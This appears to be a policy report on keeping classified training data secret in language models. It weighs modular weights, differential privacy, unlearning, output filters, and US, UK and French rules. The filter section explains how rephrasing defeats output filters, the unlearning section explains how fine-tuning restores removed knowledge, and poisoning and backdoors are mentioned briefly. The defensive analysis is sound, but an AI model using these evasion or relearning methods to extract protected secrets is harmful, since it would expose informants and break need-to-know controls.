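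Roland and colleagues, most of them at the company AE Studio, designed a method called GRAM that produces all the combinations in one pretraining run. Each layer of the model has a shared core and several small modules, one per restricted subject, and its output is

h_out = Σ mᵢ Eᵢ(h_in)

where h_in is the input to the layer, Eᵢ is the core or one of the modules, and mᵢ is a switch set to 1 or 0. The core is always on. With ten modules, the switches give the full 1,024 combinations. In a test with 800 million parameters, Roland and colleagues separated virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language about as well as separate models did, at a fifth of the training cost. The model also kept its performance when they switched on all the modules at once, whereas LoRA adapters (small sets of added weights) generally got in each other's way.

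As tested, though, GRAM has a serious flaw as a way to protect secrets. Text on a restricted subject always updates that subject's module, but in the main experiment it also updated the shared core half of the time. That is acceptable for Roland and colleagues' purpose of stopping untrusted users from getting expert help with virology, but not for an informant's name, which could end up in weights that stay on for everyone. An agency would have to prevent restricted text from ever updating the core and measure how much performance is lost. Roland and colleagues tried models of up to 5 billion parameters and have not tested whether the separation survives later training to follow instructions.

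*Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that knowledge in a language model is too entangled to divide by permission. This is a good argument against dividing an ordinary model after training, but it has less force against FlexOlmo, where the closed datasets go into separate weights from the start. Overlap remains a problem even there, because some intelligence belongs to more than one compartment. A report on a missile sale might draw on one compartment about the seller and another about the buyer, so that only people with access to both can read it. That report would need its own module, and with enough such reports the number of modules starts to climb towards the number of possible combinations of compartments.

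The switches also have to be outside the model's control. *Policy-Masked Private Experts* (2026) warns against treating a learned router as a security boundary. Its method uses the user's authenticated permissions to hide forbidden experts before the router runs. The same precaution would suit adapters, which are studied in a separate line of research. *Permit* (2026) cites two examples, AdapterSwap (2024) and Permissioned LLMs (2025). Switches can't protect a model once an enemy has its files, so a model that goes to the front should contain only the modules its users need.

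### Differential privacy and the fifty reports

Differential privacy allows a secret into the training data but limits how much any one record can affect the model. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the standard definition, which in the usual notation is

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

M is the training procedure, which includes some randomness. D and D′ are two bodies of training data that differ in a single record, for example with and without one report. S is any set of models that training might produce, such as all the models that will reveal a certain informant's name. The number ε (epsilon) limits how much the report can raise the chance of getting a model in S, and a smaller ε means stronger protection. The number δ (delta) is a very small amount added to that limit.

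Suppose ε is 2, so e^ε is about 7.4. If training without the report would produce a name-revealing model once in a million runs, training with it would do so at most about 7.4 times in a million, ignoring δ. The guarantee holds whatever anyone does with the finished model, so unlike permission checks and switches, it still protects the report if an enemy captures the weights.

The trouble is that the definition protects a record, and secrets are facts. If fifty reports contain the informant's name, removing the name from the training data means removing all fifty. Each removal can change the probability by a factor of e^ε, and these factors multiply:

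(e^ε)⁵⁰ = e^(50 × 2) = e¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2.7 × 10⁴³

A limit of 10⁴³ times one in a million gives no protection, because no probability can exceed 1. To protect the name as well as ε = 2 protects a single report, the agency would need an ε of 0.04 for each report, which requires far more noise.

Google's VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters, shows both the protection that differential privacy gives and its limits. The technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives an ε of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, and counts repeated sequences as separate records. Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain in Google's announcement that the model essentially does not know a fact that occurs in only one sequence, but can generally supply one that occurs in many. Google tested about a million samples of the training data and detected no memorisation. Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization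 from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, instead tested passages that appear at least five times in a public text collection. VaultGemma reproduced 7.6 per cent of them exactly, compared with 10.9 per cent for Gemma 2 2B, a model with a similar recipe but no differential privacy. The two results are consistent because the guarantee does not cover repeated text.

The protection made VaultGemma much less accurate. On TriviaQA, a general knowledge quiz, it scored 11.2, compared with 39.8 for an ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size and 6.0 for GPT-2, a model from 2019. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, it scored 51.8, compared with 71.3 for the Gemma 3 model and 51.1 for GPT-2. Sinha and McKenna judged it as useful as ordinary models from about five years earlier.

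Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, found that private models make more false statements, which is a worse problem for intelligence work. When they had models write articles on scientific topics, about 50 per cent of Gemma 3's claims were correct, compared with about 40 per cent of VaultGemma's. They also fine-tuned GPT-J, an older model, on articles about recent AI products. The share of correct claims rose from 32.9 to 37.7 per cent with ordinary fine-tuning, but only to 33.8 per cent with private fine-tuning at ε = 16. At ε = 8 it was 31.6 per cent, no better than before fine-tuning.

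In a further experiment, Ramesh and colleagues taught GPT-2 invented facts. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once in each of fifteen passes through the data. With ε at 13 or below, it learned none of them, even those that appeared sixty times in each pass. These are small models, but the problem does not depend on size, because differential privacy keeps a rare fact secret by preventing the model from learning it. Rare facts are a large part of what an agency would train a model to learn.

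Private training makes more sense when the model needs to learn something general. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) trained models privately on people's preferences between answers, with little loss in performance. An agency could use such a method to teach a model what analysts like in a brief, and supply the facts through retrieval.

*Hush! Protecting Secrets During Model Training* (Ganesh, McMahan and colleagues, 2025) directly addresses the case of the fifty reports. Its example is a trading firm whose teams must not see each other's code, a commercial form of need-to-know. The firm lists its secrets, marks which records contain each one, and sets a limit on the risk for each secret. Someone who could guess the secret with probability p before seeing the model must not be able to guess it with probability above r afterwards. An algorithm then reduces how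 often training uses the records that contain the most sensitive secrets. In the paper's experiments, this allowed training with about one-eighth as much noise as ordinary private training on the whole dataset.

The method does not try to hide which secrets exist, so relaxing precautions seems unwise to me when a secret's existence is itself secret.

Intelligence agencies often need to hide exactly that. Ganesh and colleagues also say the hardest part in practice is identifying the secrets and the records that contain them. Classification markings would help, but they apply to whole documents and paragraphs rather than individual secrets, and an informant may appear under several code names.

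A buyer can't judge a supplier's promise of "differential privacy" without knowing ε, δ and what counts as one record. NIST, the US standards institute, describes the technique as relatively mature but lacking in standards, and in 2025 it issued final guidelines for evaluating such claims.

### Unlearning

Sometimes an agency discovers only after training a model that a report should not have been in the data. Unlearning methods adjust the model's weights so that it stops giving answers based on the report but otherwise behaves as before. This takes much less computation than retraining, and the removal can look complete to an ordinary user.

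Retraining, however, can bring back knowledge that a model seemed to have unlearned. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) describes a test by Deeb and Roger in which the tester makes a model unlearn a set of facts, fine-tunes it on some of them, and asks about the others. If the model can then recall the others, it had only stopped reporting them. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous abilities that one well-known method had removed. It cites the conclusion that current methods mainly obscure knowledge. Roland and colleagues also found that fine-tuning mostly reversed the effects of the unlearning method they tested.

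Removed material may return even without an attacker. According to *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), models recovered removed answers after training on harmless text that had the same format but was about different people or things. Intelligence reports follow fixed templates, so routine fine-tuning on new reports could restore material the agency had removed.

Newer unlearning methods make removed knowledge harder to recover. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reduces how much knowledge retraining recovers, and the method in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) resists recovery better than common alternatives but falls short of a model retrained from scratch. Strong forgetting can also damage the model's other abilities. *Rethinking Supervision Targets for Multimodal LLM Unlearning* (2026) tested a model that handles images and text. Attacks on the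 most robust method succeeded only 8.8 per cent of the time, but the model's average score on two general tests fell to 35.1.

Unlearning reduces the risk from colleagues, because an analyst with only a chat window cannot fine-tune the model. It is a poor defence against anyone who holds the weights. After a spillage, an agency with a modular model can do better by deleting the affected module and retraining only that part.

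### Filters on outputs

A filter is a separate program that checks each answer before the user sees it and blocks it if it appears to contain something the user is not allowed to see. Filters are cheap, they work with any model, and an administrator can update one in minutes. They are good at catching exact strings such as code names, and a log of blocked answers may expose an insider who keeps asking for restricted information.

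A filter leaves the secret in the model, and *Capability-Gated Language Models* (2026) points out that the underlying computation remains reachable. A user can ask for the answer in another language, or in pieces that look harmless separately. Suppose a filter stops 98 per cent of improper requests and each rephrasing is an independent attempt. Someone who tries 100 versions then succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. A stricter filter blocks more legitimate answers, and a list of forbidden names is itself highly classified. An enemy who has the weights can run the model without the filter.

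### Combining the remedies

An agency can combine these approaches. The evidence favours fine-tuning a model on material that all its users may read, so that it learns the vocabulary and formats, and keeping narrower secrets in a library with permission checks. Modules are worth the effort where a compartment holds patterns that retrieval can't convey. Filters can catch some mistakes, but officials should not rely on them when deciding who may use the model.

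| Remedy | What it guarantees | What it only makes likelier | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval with permission checks | The model receives no document that the user may not read, if the markings and the check are correct | The search finds every document the answer needs | Slower search or more storage; weak answers about whole collections |
| A model for each combination | The weights hold nothing from other compartments, if the markings are correct | Users inside a compartment obtain only what their work requires | Up to 1,024 models for ten compartments, and up to 512 to retrain when one report is withdrawn |
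| Switchable modules | The same as separate models, if restricted data never change the shared weights | Modules trained apart work well together | Some accuracy; a trusted switch outside the model; extra modules for overlapping secrets |
| Differential privacy | A limit on the influence of any one record, even if an enemy has the weights | A fact repeated in many records stays hidden | Much lower accuracy, more false statements, and few rare facts learned |
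| Unlearning | Nothing | Ordinary users do not obtain the removed material | Some general ability; new tests after every later fine-tuning |
| Output filters | Nothing about what the model has learned | The system stops a forbidden answer | Legitimate answers blocked; a secret list to protect |

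## Which US rules cover classified training data now?

A US agency choosing among these remedies works under rules written for documents, people and computers, mostly before anyone proposed training a language model on classified information. The rules thoroughly cover the reports used in training but give little guidance on the resulting weights. Since December 2025, Congress and the White House have ordered new rules on AI security. They have mainly told officials to write policies, and they require very little of the result to be public.

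### The older rules, followed through one training run

If a company fine-tunes a model on secret reports about foreign armoured brigades, those reports fall under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009 and which governs most classified information. An official may classify information only if the government owns or controls it, it belongs to one of the order's listed subjects (such as military plans or intelligence sources), and the official can describe the damage that disclosure would cause. The document must show its classification level, who classified it and when the classification ends, with a separate marking on each paragraph or other portion. A reader needs a clearance, a signed non-disclosure agreement and a need to know. Nuclear weapons design falls under a separate statute, the Atomic Energy Act, which has its own markings.

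The company and its engineers fall under the industrial security rule, Part 117 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Before the company can receive the reports, the government must clear the company itself, which includes checking for foreign ownership or control. The company must also report any loss or suspected compromise of classified material and run a programme to detect insider threats. Each classified contract comes with a form that specifies what is classified and at what level. For two years after the contract ends, the company may normally keep classified material that it received or generated, unless the government objects. This includes the weights if they count as classified material.

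Computers that hold classified training data are national security systems, a legal category that includes any system handling classified information and any that forms part of a weapon. Officials rate the damage that a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would cause as low, moderate or high, then select security controls from NIST's catalogue. The controls govern who can log in, what the system records and how staff respond to a breach. They protect a file of model weights much as they protect any other file, but someone who never opens the file can still learn what is in the weights from the model's answers.

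If training takes place in a commercial cloud, the provider also needs approval at Impact Level 6 (IL6). The approval covers the provider's buildings, staff, networks and separation from other customers, but not whether reports from two compartments may be used to train the same model.

The last layer is the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which the Pentagon began writing into contracts in November 2025. The first of its three levels has 15 basic requirements, the second has 110, and the third adds 24 more for the most sensitive programmes. CMMC protects unclassified government information on contractors' own networks, so it would apply to the company's office email about the project but not to the secret reports.

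These layers do not cover the base model, because weights trained on public text before the company had any defence contract generally contain no classified or controlled government information. If a foreign intelligence service tampered with those weights, the tampering would still affect every military model built on them.

### Section 1512 and the Pentagon's own systems

Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) every year to authorise spending and give the Pentagon instructions. The act for fiscal year 2026 became law on 18 December 2025. Its Section 1512 gave the secretary of defense 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to develop and implement a department-wide policy on AI security. The section is available as *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws.

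The policy must cover the whole life of a system, set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring, and address a list of threats specific to AI. Some of these are attacks on the model as software, such as serialization attacks, in which someone hides malicious code in the file that stores a model and the code runs when an engineer loads it. The list also includes "model extraction", but in security work that usually means building a copy of a model from its answers, not extracting its training data.

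The item in Section 1512 that matters most for classified training is "data leakage", which Congress did not define. The Pentagon could read the term narrowly, as the escape of data to outsiders, and write a policy about networks and downloads. It could also read the term to include an Iraq analyst's AI assistant revealing a source in China, which would require rules about which reports may train which model. Section 1512 permits either reading and does not mention classification levels, compartments or need-to-know.

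Section 1512's list does not name data poisoning, although the policy must protect systems against "corruption and unauthorized manipulation". The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) includes poisoning and counterfeit parts in its summary of Section 1512, but the statute puts both in Section 1513.

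Section 1512 also required the Pentagon to review how well its current practices work and report to the two armed services committees by 31 August 2026. The report had to identify gaps in protection against AI-specific threats and assess the risks of software that staff use without permission, including models from foreign countries of concern. It also had to list any further powers or money the department needs. A frank report would be the best single account of how well the Pentagon protects its models.

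### Section 1513 and the suppliers

Section 1513 comes closer to addressing training data. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) defines "covered" technology as any AI system that the Pentagon acquires, together with the components used to develop and deploy it. The definition expressly includes source code, model weights, the methods used to build the system, the data used to develop it and the software used to evaluate it. A covered entity is any organisation that develops, deploys, stores or hosts such technology under an agreement with the Pentagon.

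Once the Pentagon acquires a system built on a base model that a company trained on public text, the model's weights are covered even though they contain no secrets. Read literally, the language also covers the web text used to train it. Congress softened this by asking for requirements narrowly tailored to what each company does, so a firm that only hosts a model should not face the same demands as the firm that trained it.

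The secretary must write a security framework and make it binding on contractors by amending the Pentagon's contract regulations or by "other similar action". The framework must address insiders, poisoned data, tampering, and the theft or accidental exposure of systems and data. It should build on existing schemes where feasible, including CMMC, which helps companies that already hold a CMMC certificate. But CMMC was still under review in June 2026, when the House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 CITI En Bloc 1*, a package of proposed amendments, included a request for a briefing on that review.

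Protection should be proportional to the harm that theft or tampering would do. Congress also wanted the framework to prioritize the most capable systems, which are likely to interest the strongest attackers. The strictest requirements for these systems must provide protection "similar to the protection offered by national security systems". In practice, a company might have to guard the weights of an unclassified commercial model almost as if they were secret, which would be a large change if its researchers expect to open new models on an ordinary office network.

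Capability is a poor guide to how secret a system's training data is, however. The vehicle recogniser on a drone is a small model that no ranking of capable systems would include, yet it may have been trained on secret imagery and an enemy may well capture it. If the Pentagon ranked systems by capability alone, it could end up protecting a chatbot trained on no secret data better than a recogniser trained on thousands of secret images. It can avoid this by using the general rule about proportional protection, which allows it to consider what a thief would gain.

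Section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework or the contract rules, though the framework must include its own timetable. The only fixed date was 16 June 2026, when the secretary owed Congress a progress update, a requirement the Pentagon could meet even if it had barely begun the work.

### How much may security slow things down?

Under Section 1513, the secretary must also weigh the cost of slowing AI development and deployment against the benefit of reducing security risks. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) doubt that the Pentagon will weigh the two evenly in *The NDAA*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI. They cite a strategy memo that Secretary Pete Hegseth issued on 9 January 2026, which contains the phrases "speed wins" and "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here concerns whether a model behaves as its makers and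 users intend, so the memo does not directly rank speed above secrecy, but it suggests that the Pentagon would choose speed in a close decision.

There is a good case that delay does harm. Analysts without a useful model miss things, and a small supplier may give up on defence work if compliance takes a year. The Pentagon has just had to replace a supplier quickly, and rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow would leave it with fewer alternatives.

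But officials can correct one kind of mistake more easily than the other. The Pentagon can relax an overly strict control a month later, with some time lost. No later rule can recover weights containing informants' names once a foreign service has copied them. It would therefore make sense to favor speed where the data are unclassified and retraining can undo a mistake, and to favor it much less once the weights contain secrets. Section 1513 leaves room for this because it calls for requirements that match the risk.

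Other parts of the same act pull in both directions. The Congressional Research Service's overview describes a ban on AI from DeepSeek and from companies in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, with waivers for purposes such as research and evaluation, which limits the base models that an engineer may start from. It also describes mandatory timelines for the officials who authorise cloud systems to operate. For the intelligence agencies, Section 6603 orders testing standards for public models in classified settings. The nine qualities that the overview lists for those tests include fairness, lawfulness and trustworthiness, but none is the ability to keep a secret. (Section 1533 sets up a separate framework for assessing models, due in June 2027.)

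### The June 2026 memorandum

President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. It covers the military, the intelligence agencies and any other agency with a national security role, so it applies more widely than the two sections of the defence act. It immediately revoked NSM-25, the Biden administration's memorandum on the same subject, and the guidance issued under it, but officials had 90 days to write a replacement governance policy.

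Most of NSPM-11 is about faster adoption, but it also covers secrecy and sabotage. Agencies must test their systems and protect the confidentiality and integrity of the AI they adopt. They must also ensure, through contracts or otherwise, that no company or adversary can disable a model the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This addresses Emil Michael's worry about a rogue developer who poisons a model, at least for changes made after delivery, but it would not catch a backdoor already present when the model arrived.

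The memorandum defines AI security to include "data pipelines and labeling systems", so it covers a labeller who tags missile launchers as lorries. The intelligence director, the secretary of defense and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) had 120 days to write a joint strategy with baseline security practices for all the agencies. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), expects the government to turn the memorandum's policies into contract requirements, as Section 1513 also envisages. A supplier could then face two sets of AI security rules unless officials draft the two sets together. NSPM-11 also orders a test range and standard test methods.

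The Committee on National Security Systems, which sets security rules for classified computers, and the White House budget office were responsible for the replacement governance policy. Under NSPM-11, they should keep it as close as is appropriate to the budget office's guidance for other government AI. That guidance covers topics such as impact assessments and human oversight, and it wasn't written for classified systems. Consistency will help agencies that run both kinds of system, but it won't produce a rule on compartments.

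A separate memorandum, NSPM-12, deals with the security of national security systems, the class of computers on which any classified training would run.

### Sharing models between enclaves

NSPM-11's most consequential instruction for classified training gave the intelligence director, the secretaries of defense and energy and the NSA director 120 days to start joint exchanges of AI data and models, "accessible across multiple enclaves". The memorandum also asks agencies to make customised AI available across the national security agencies where possible. Sharing is meant to ensure that if the Army has paid people to label 100,000 images of armoured vehicles, for example, the Air Force does not have to pay for the same work again.

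Agencies already move documents between enclaves of different levels, using guards, which are devices that check each file before it passes. A guard can read the markings on a report and search the text for forbidden words. It can't do the same with a file of weights. Whoever sends a model through the exchange therefore has to decide in advance who may receive it, and the cautious answer follows from the training data:

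level(w) = max level(d), compartments(w) = ∪ compartments(d)

where d runs over all the documents in the training data. The model takes the highest level of any document and every compartment that any document belongs to, so a user must have access to all of them.

This rule is safe, but it quickly shrinks the number of people who can use a model from the exchange. Suppose 10,000 analysts have the right clearance, each compartment admits one in five of them, and admissions are independent. A model trained on data from three compartments would be open to an expected 10,000 × 0.2³ = 80 analysts. With ten compartments, the expected number is 0.001, effectively nobody. Real admissions overlap, so the true numbers would be higher, but they would still fall as compartments are added. Officials who want the exchange to be widely used will be tempted to mark models lower than their training data,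 and NSPM-11's public text has no test for when that is acceptable. They could avoid much of the problem by exchanging only models trained on widely shared material.

### What was due, and who would know

By early December 2026 every date below had passed.

| What was due | Who was responsible | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon AI security policy (Section 1512) | Secretary of defense | 16 June | The department; no duty to publish |
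| Progress update on the supplier framework (Section 1513) | Secretary of defense | 16 June | Congressional defence committees |
| Report on current AI security practices (Section 1512) | Secretary of defense | 31 August | Armed services committees |
| Governance policy for AI in national security systems (NSPM-11) | Committee on National Security Systems and budget office | 3 September | Agencies; no duty to publish |
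| Classified annex (NSPM-11) | Not named | 3 September | Cleared officials |
| Strategy with baseline security practices (NSPM-11) | Intelligence director, secretary of defense and NSA director | 3 October | White House officials, for review before publication |
| Data and model exchanges (NSPM-11) | Intelligence director, secretaries of defense and energy, and NSA director | 3 October | Agencies; work had only to begin |

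These dates are deadlines, and the texts that set them do not show whether anyone delivered the work. If nothing has been published, that does not prove an item is late. Only the baseline practices are meant for publication, and their October deadline was for sending them to the White House, which has no fixed time for its review. Basumallik and colleagues had the same difficulty with another body that the act created, a steering committee on advanced AI. At the end of June they found no public sign that the Pentagon had set it up by the 1 April deadline, but they noted that the law did not require the department to announce it.

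Congress is better placed than the public because it should have received two of these documents and can ask for the rest. A company deciding how to build its training systems may be in the worst position, because it knows that rules covering weights and training data are coming but may have to commit money before it sees them.

### The 2027 defence bill

The next defence act may add two practical measures. On 8 December 2026, the House and Senate armed services committees released a text negotiated from the Senate committee's version and the bill that the House passed on 22 July (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2026). On 30 June, the House had rejected the rule for debating its bill by 224 votes to 198, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). As of 8 December, both chambers still had to pass the negotiated text and the president had to sign it before it could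 become law.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) lists Section 234 in its table of contents as a pilot programme for "automated data security posture management technologies" for AI. Such software scans an organisation's storage for sensitive data, checks who can access it and warns of mistakes, such as a folder of secret reports that a whole department can open.

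The pilot began as a June amendment by Representative Richard McCormick, which appears in the House Armed Services Committee's package. In that version, the Army would have 90 days from enactment to start a three-year pilot. It would have to buy at least one commercial product, try it on at least one AI system already in use, and test whether the product can find corrupted or manipulated data and restore the original. The negotiated section has the same title, but its terms may differ.

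Such a tool could stop the engineer from loading the wrong folder, because it checks files before training begins. It would help much less after training, because it finds secrets by recognising text or markings, and a secret that a model has memorised is no longer in that form. The trial would also cover only one product on one Army system, so it cannot show how well these tools work with imagery or in a top secret enclave.

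The other measure is a central programme for reporting AI failures and weaknesses. The subcommittee text in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, dated May 2026, would require staff across the Pentagon to report them promptly to a single official, who would look for patterns and issue warnings. The official would decide whether each report needs a response locally, from the programme concerned or from the whole department. For department-wide cases, the system's owners would need a written plan and proof that they had made the fixes before they could keep using the system. Congress would receive an unclassified summary every year from 2027 to 2031, with a classified annex if necessary.

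Basumallik and colleagues note that both chambers' committee drafts had provisions on incident reporting, but the final act may differ. Even as drafted, the programme would not fit training data leaks neatly. An "incident" is an event in which an AI system does something, such as causing security harm or operating in a way that could have caused it. A model that has memorised an informant's name but not yet repeated it hasn't done anything, so it would more naturally count as a "vulnerability", an exploitable weakness that could lead to unauthorised behaviour. Staff would have to report that too.

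The draft would protect anyone who reports in good faith, including employees of subcontractors, from punishment "on the basis of that report alone". This is useful because an engineer who discovers a spill has often caused it. But the protection seems to cover only the act of reporting, so the department could still punish any mishandling of classified information that the report reveals, and an engineer who understands this may choose not to report.

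### Do the rules say how to classify weights?

Executive Order 13526, the industrial security rule, Sections 1512 and 1513, and the public text of NSPM-11 contain no specific instruction on how to classify model weights. Section 1513 lists weights as something to protect but does not assign them a classification level.

A defender of the present system could reply that no special instruction is needed, because the executive order applies to information in any physical form, which must include numbers on a disk. The order also defines derivative classification to include "generating in new form" information that is already classified. Fine-tuning on secret reports arguably does that, so the engineer should mark the weights secret.

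This is a good answer for ordinary cases, and an agency without better guidance should follow it. But it assumes that the new material contains the classified information, and it is uncertain whether a model does. Unlike the author of a summary, who knows what went into it, an engineer does not know which reports a fine-tuned model has memorised. Portion marking does not work for a model, because nobody can label the particular weights that encode a fact such as the size of a brigade's fuel reserve.

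If an official instead treats the weights as new information that needs a fresh decision, the order favours the lower level when there is significant doubt about the right one, and no classification when there is significant doubt about the need to classify. Doubt about what a model contains is normal, so officials could mark a model lower under this rule, or not at all, when the derivative rule would have them mark it as high as its sources. Treating the weights as derivative is safer, because an agency then doesn't gain a lower marking by failing to test its models.

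The choice affects how soldiers can use a small drone. If its vehicle recogniser is secret because the training images were, soldiers must store, transport and account for the drone as classified equipment, and sending it over enemy lines risks giving the enemy a secret. If the recogniser is unclassified, a unit can treat the drone as expendable. An army that wants thousands of cheap drones will strongly prefer unclassified recognisers, but it needs some agreed evidence that the training images can't be recovered from them.

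Unclassified training data can raise the question as well. The order allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal something that none reveals alone. For example, ten thousand maintenance records might each be harmless, but a model trained on all of them might be able to estimate how many of a squadron's aircraft can fly. The first, unclassified stage of fine-tuning could therefore still involve secrets.

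Non-public rules may settle some of this. Agencies write classification guides for their programmes, and some of these guides are themselves classified. Agencies can also use the form attached to a contract to specify that the weights are secret. The classified annex to NSPM-11 may go further. Such guidance can work well for one project, but two agencies can reach opposite conclusions about similar models and discover the conflict when they try to exchange them.

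### Do they say how to clean up a spill?

NIST's general catalogue of controls includes one for spillage. Under that control, an organisation should identify the information involved, alert the right people by a separate channel, isolate the contaminated system, remove the information and look for other systems it may have reached. NSPM-11 defines "AI incident response" to include recovery from "data loss or spillage", but its public orders never use the defined term, so the definition may be there for the classified annex.

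Suppose an engineer loads a folder from the wrong compartment into a fine-tuning run and a colleague notices two weeks later. The first steps of the response work as well for a model as for an email server. Staff can identify the reports if the training program kept a list of every document it used, and an administrator can take the model offline within minutes.

The ordinary removal procedure is not enough for a model. On an email server, staff delete the message and wipe or destroy the affected disks. Deleting all of a model's weights certainly removes the secret, but it also discards everything else the model learned. If staff saved a copy of the weights before the folder went in, they can restart from there and lose two weeks. But training programs usually shuffle their data, so the reports may have affected the weights from the first hour. In that case, the last clean copy is the model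 from before the run began.

An official could instead keep the model and try to make it unlearn the reports. The general rule requires the information to be removed but does not define removal from a set of weights. The official could ask testers to try to extract the reports and approve the model if they fail, but the rule sets no number of attempts or acceptable success rate. Later training can also restore unlearned material, so an official who has a clean copy of the model should return to it.

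Finding other contaminated systems is also harder. Staff would need to trace copies of the weights, models fine-tuned from them, stored answers, and any later training data that the model helped generate. A secret could pass to a second model through unmarked text, which a search for marked files would miss.

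## What do other states and alliances require?

The United Kingdom has a published rule for classifying trained models, a question the public US rules leave open. The rule appears in the Ministry of Defence directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936. A model built with classified data "must assume at least the same classification", and officials must consider whether the combined data calls for a higher one. A British engineer who fine-tunes a model on secret reports therefore marks the weights at least secret, without first having to find out what the model has memorised.

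### How far the British rule reaches

The rule applies to models "developed using" classified data, which may cover more than training. JSP 936 distinguishes training data from test data, which the developers use to decide when a model has trained enough, and from verification data, which a separate team uses to check the result. On a natural reading of the rule, a vehicle recogniser trained only on public photographs becomes secret if its developers tested it on secret images during development. That seems too strict, since deciding when to stop training puts very little information from the test images into the weights. A project can avoid the problem by letting only the verification team use the secret images.

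The rule covers how staff must store the weights but not which cleared people may query them, because it does not mention compartments or need-to-know. JSP 936 has no equivalent rule for a model's answers, although the ministry's internal security policies also apply.

The rule is also awkward for cheap drones, because a recogniser trained on secret imagery is secret even if testers recover nothing from it. After assessing the extra risk, teams may adapt requirements that they cannot meet, but this one is probably not impossible to meet just because it makes drones expensive to handle. British forces that want expendable drones therefore have a good reason to train their recognisers on unclassified imagery.

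### Data and suppliers

JSP 936 uses "must" for compulsory steps and "should" for recommended ones. Teams must record where training data came from, starting at the point of collection, and control changes to the data as carefully as changes to the model. They must also document the provenance of data from suppliers and third parties, partly to make sure that nobody has planted a weakness in the data.

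Taken literally, this requirement would exclude most commercial language models, because nobody can trace the origin of all the web text they were trained on. The directive offers an alternative when a supplier builds on other companies' software or data. The ministry's team must then require a compelling argument that doing so has not undermined confidence in the finished system. That is realistic, but an argument protects less well against false material planted in web text than a record of the data's origin does.

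The directive advises teams to consider giving rare classes extra weight in the training data so that the model learns to recognise them, but this may work against secrecy. A team training a vehicle recogniser, for example, might repeat the few available pictures of a new missile launcher. Noor and colleagues found that repetition greatly increased leakage from language models. If image models behave similarly, the pictures that are hardest to obtain would be the most likely to leak. Where possible, collecting more pictures of the launcher would avoid this problem.

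Contracts should also establish who owns the data, algorithms and models. Doing so would answer a question that the Pentagon's March 2026 plan, as reported, leaves open, but this is only a recommendation. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) states that in October 2025 parts of the ministry were still reporting a "pressing need for more consistent contract terms".

### Who signs

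Projects with greater ethical risk need more senior approval. Security counts towards that risk, because the ministry's ethical principles require systems to be "demonstrably reliable, robust and secure". The Army, for example, can approve its own projects when the risk is minor or moderate. Major risks need oversight from the centre of the ministry, such as the committee that approves investments. Critical risks go to the second permanent secretary, a senior civil servant, or in exceptional cases to ministers.

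The rating measures the risk that remains if the safeguards work as intended. A team that relies on an output filter could therefore give its model a low rating by assuming that the filter works, even though a persistent user can often get past such filters.

Each organisation in the UK Ministry of Defence must also appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer. Its board must send the second permanent secretary a yearly statement of assurance backed by auditable evidence. By October 2025, 17 organisations had named an officer. These officers ensure that procedures exist, but they do not develop, test or certify systems, so a signed statement is not evidence that anyone has tried to extract secrets from a particular model. The ministry said the whole effort was at a "formative stage" and that the shortage of qualified people was the biggest challenge.

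JSP 936 still guided British practice in 2026. Whittaker's *AI and Defence* describes a handbook that the UK Ministry of Defence's Defence AI Centre published that year to help teams apply the directive, with templates for documenting models, data and whole systems. The directive may be revised. The ministry promised to review it at least every two years, so a review of the November 2024 version was due by November 2026. The ministry's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025) show that officials were discussing an update in December 2025, and that outside advisers wanted it to address AI agents and cyber security.

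### France's own supercomputer

Under the Pentagon's plan, companies would train copies of their models in accredited data centres. France has built its own classified training facility. In May 2024 it launched AMIAD, the AI agency of its Ministry of the Armed Forces. That October the ministry announced that Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Orange would install Europe's most powerful classified AI supercomputer at Mont-Valérien, just outside Paris. The ministry inaugurated the supercomputer in September 2025, according to AASSDN's *AMIAD, une agence clé pour l’IA de défense*.

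Army Recognition's *U.S. faces competition in military AI race from French Asgard* reports that France's Asgard computer is meant for training and running models that cannot leave a secure environment. It is part of a programme worth more than €2 billion by 2030, according to a January 2025 hearing at the Assemblée nationale.

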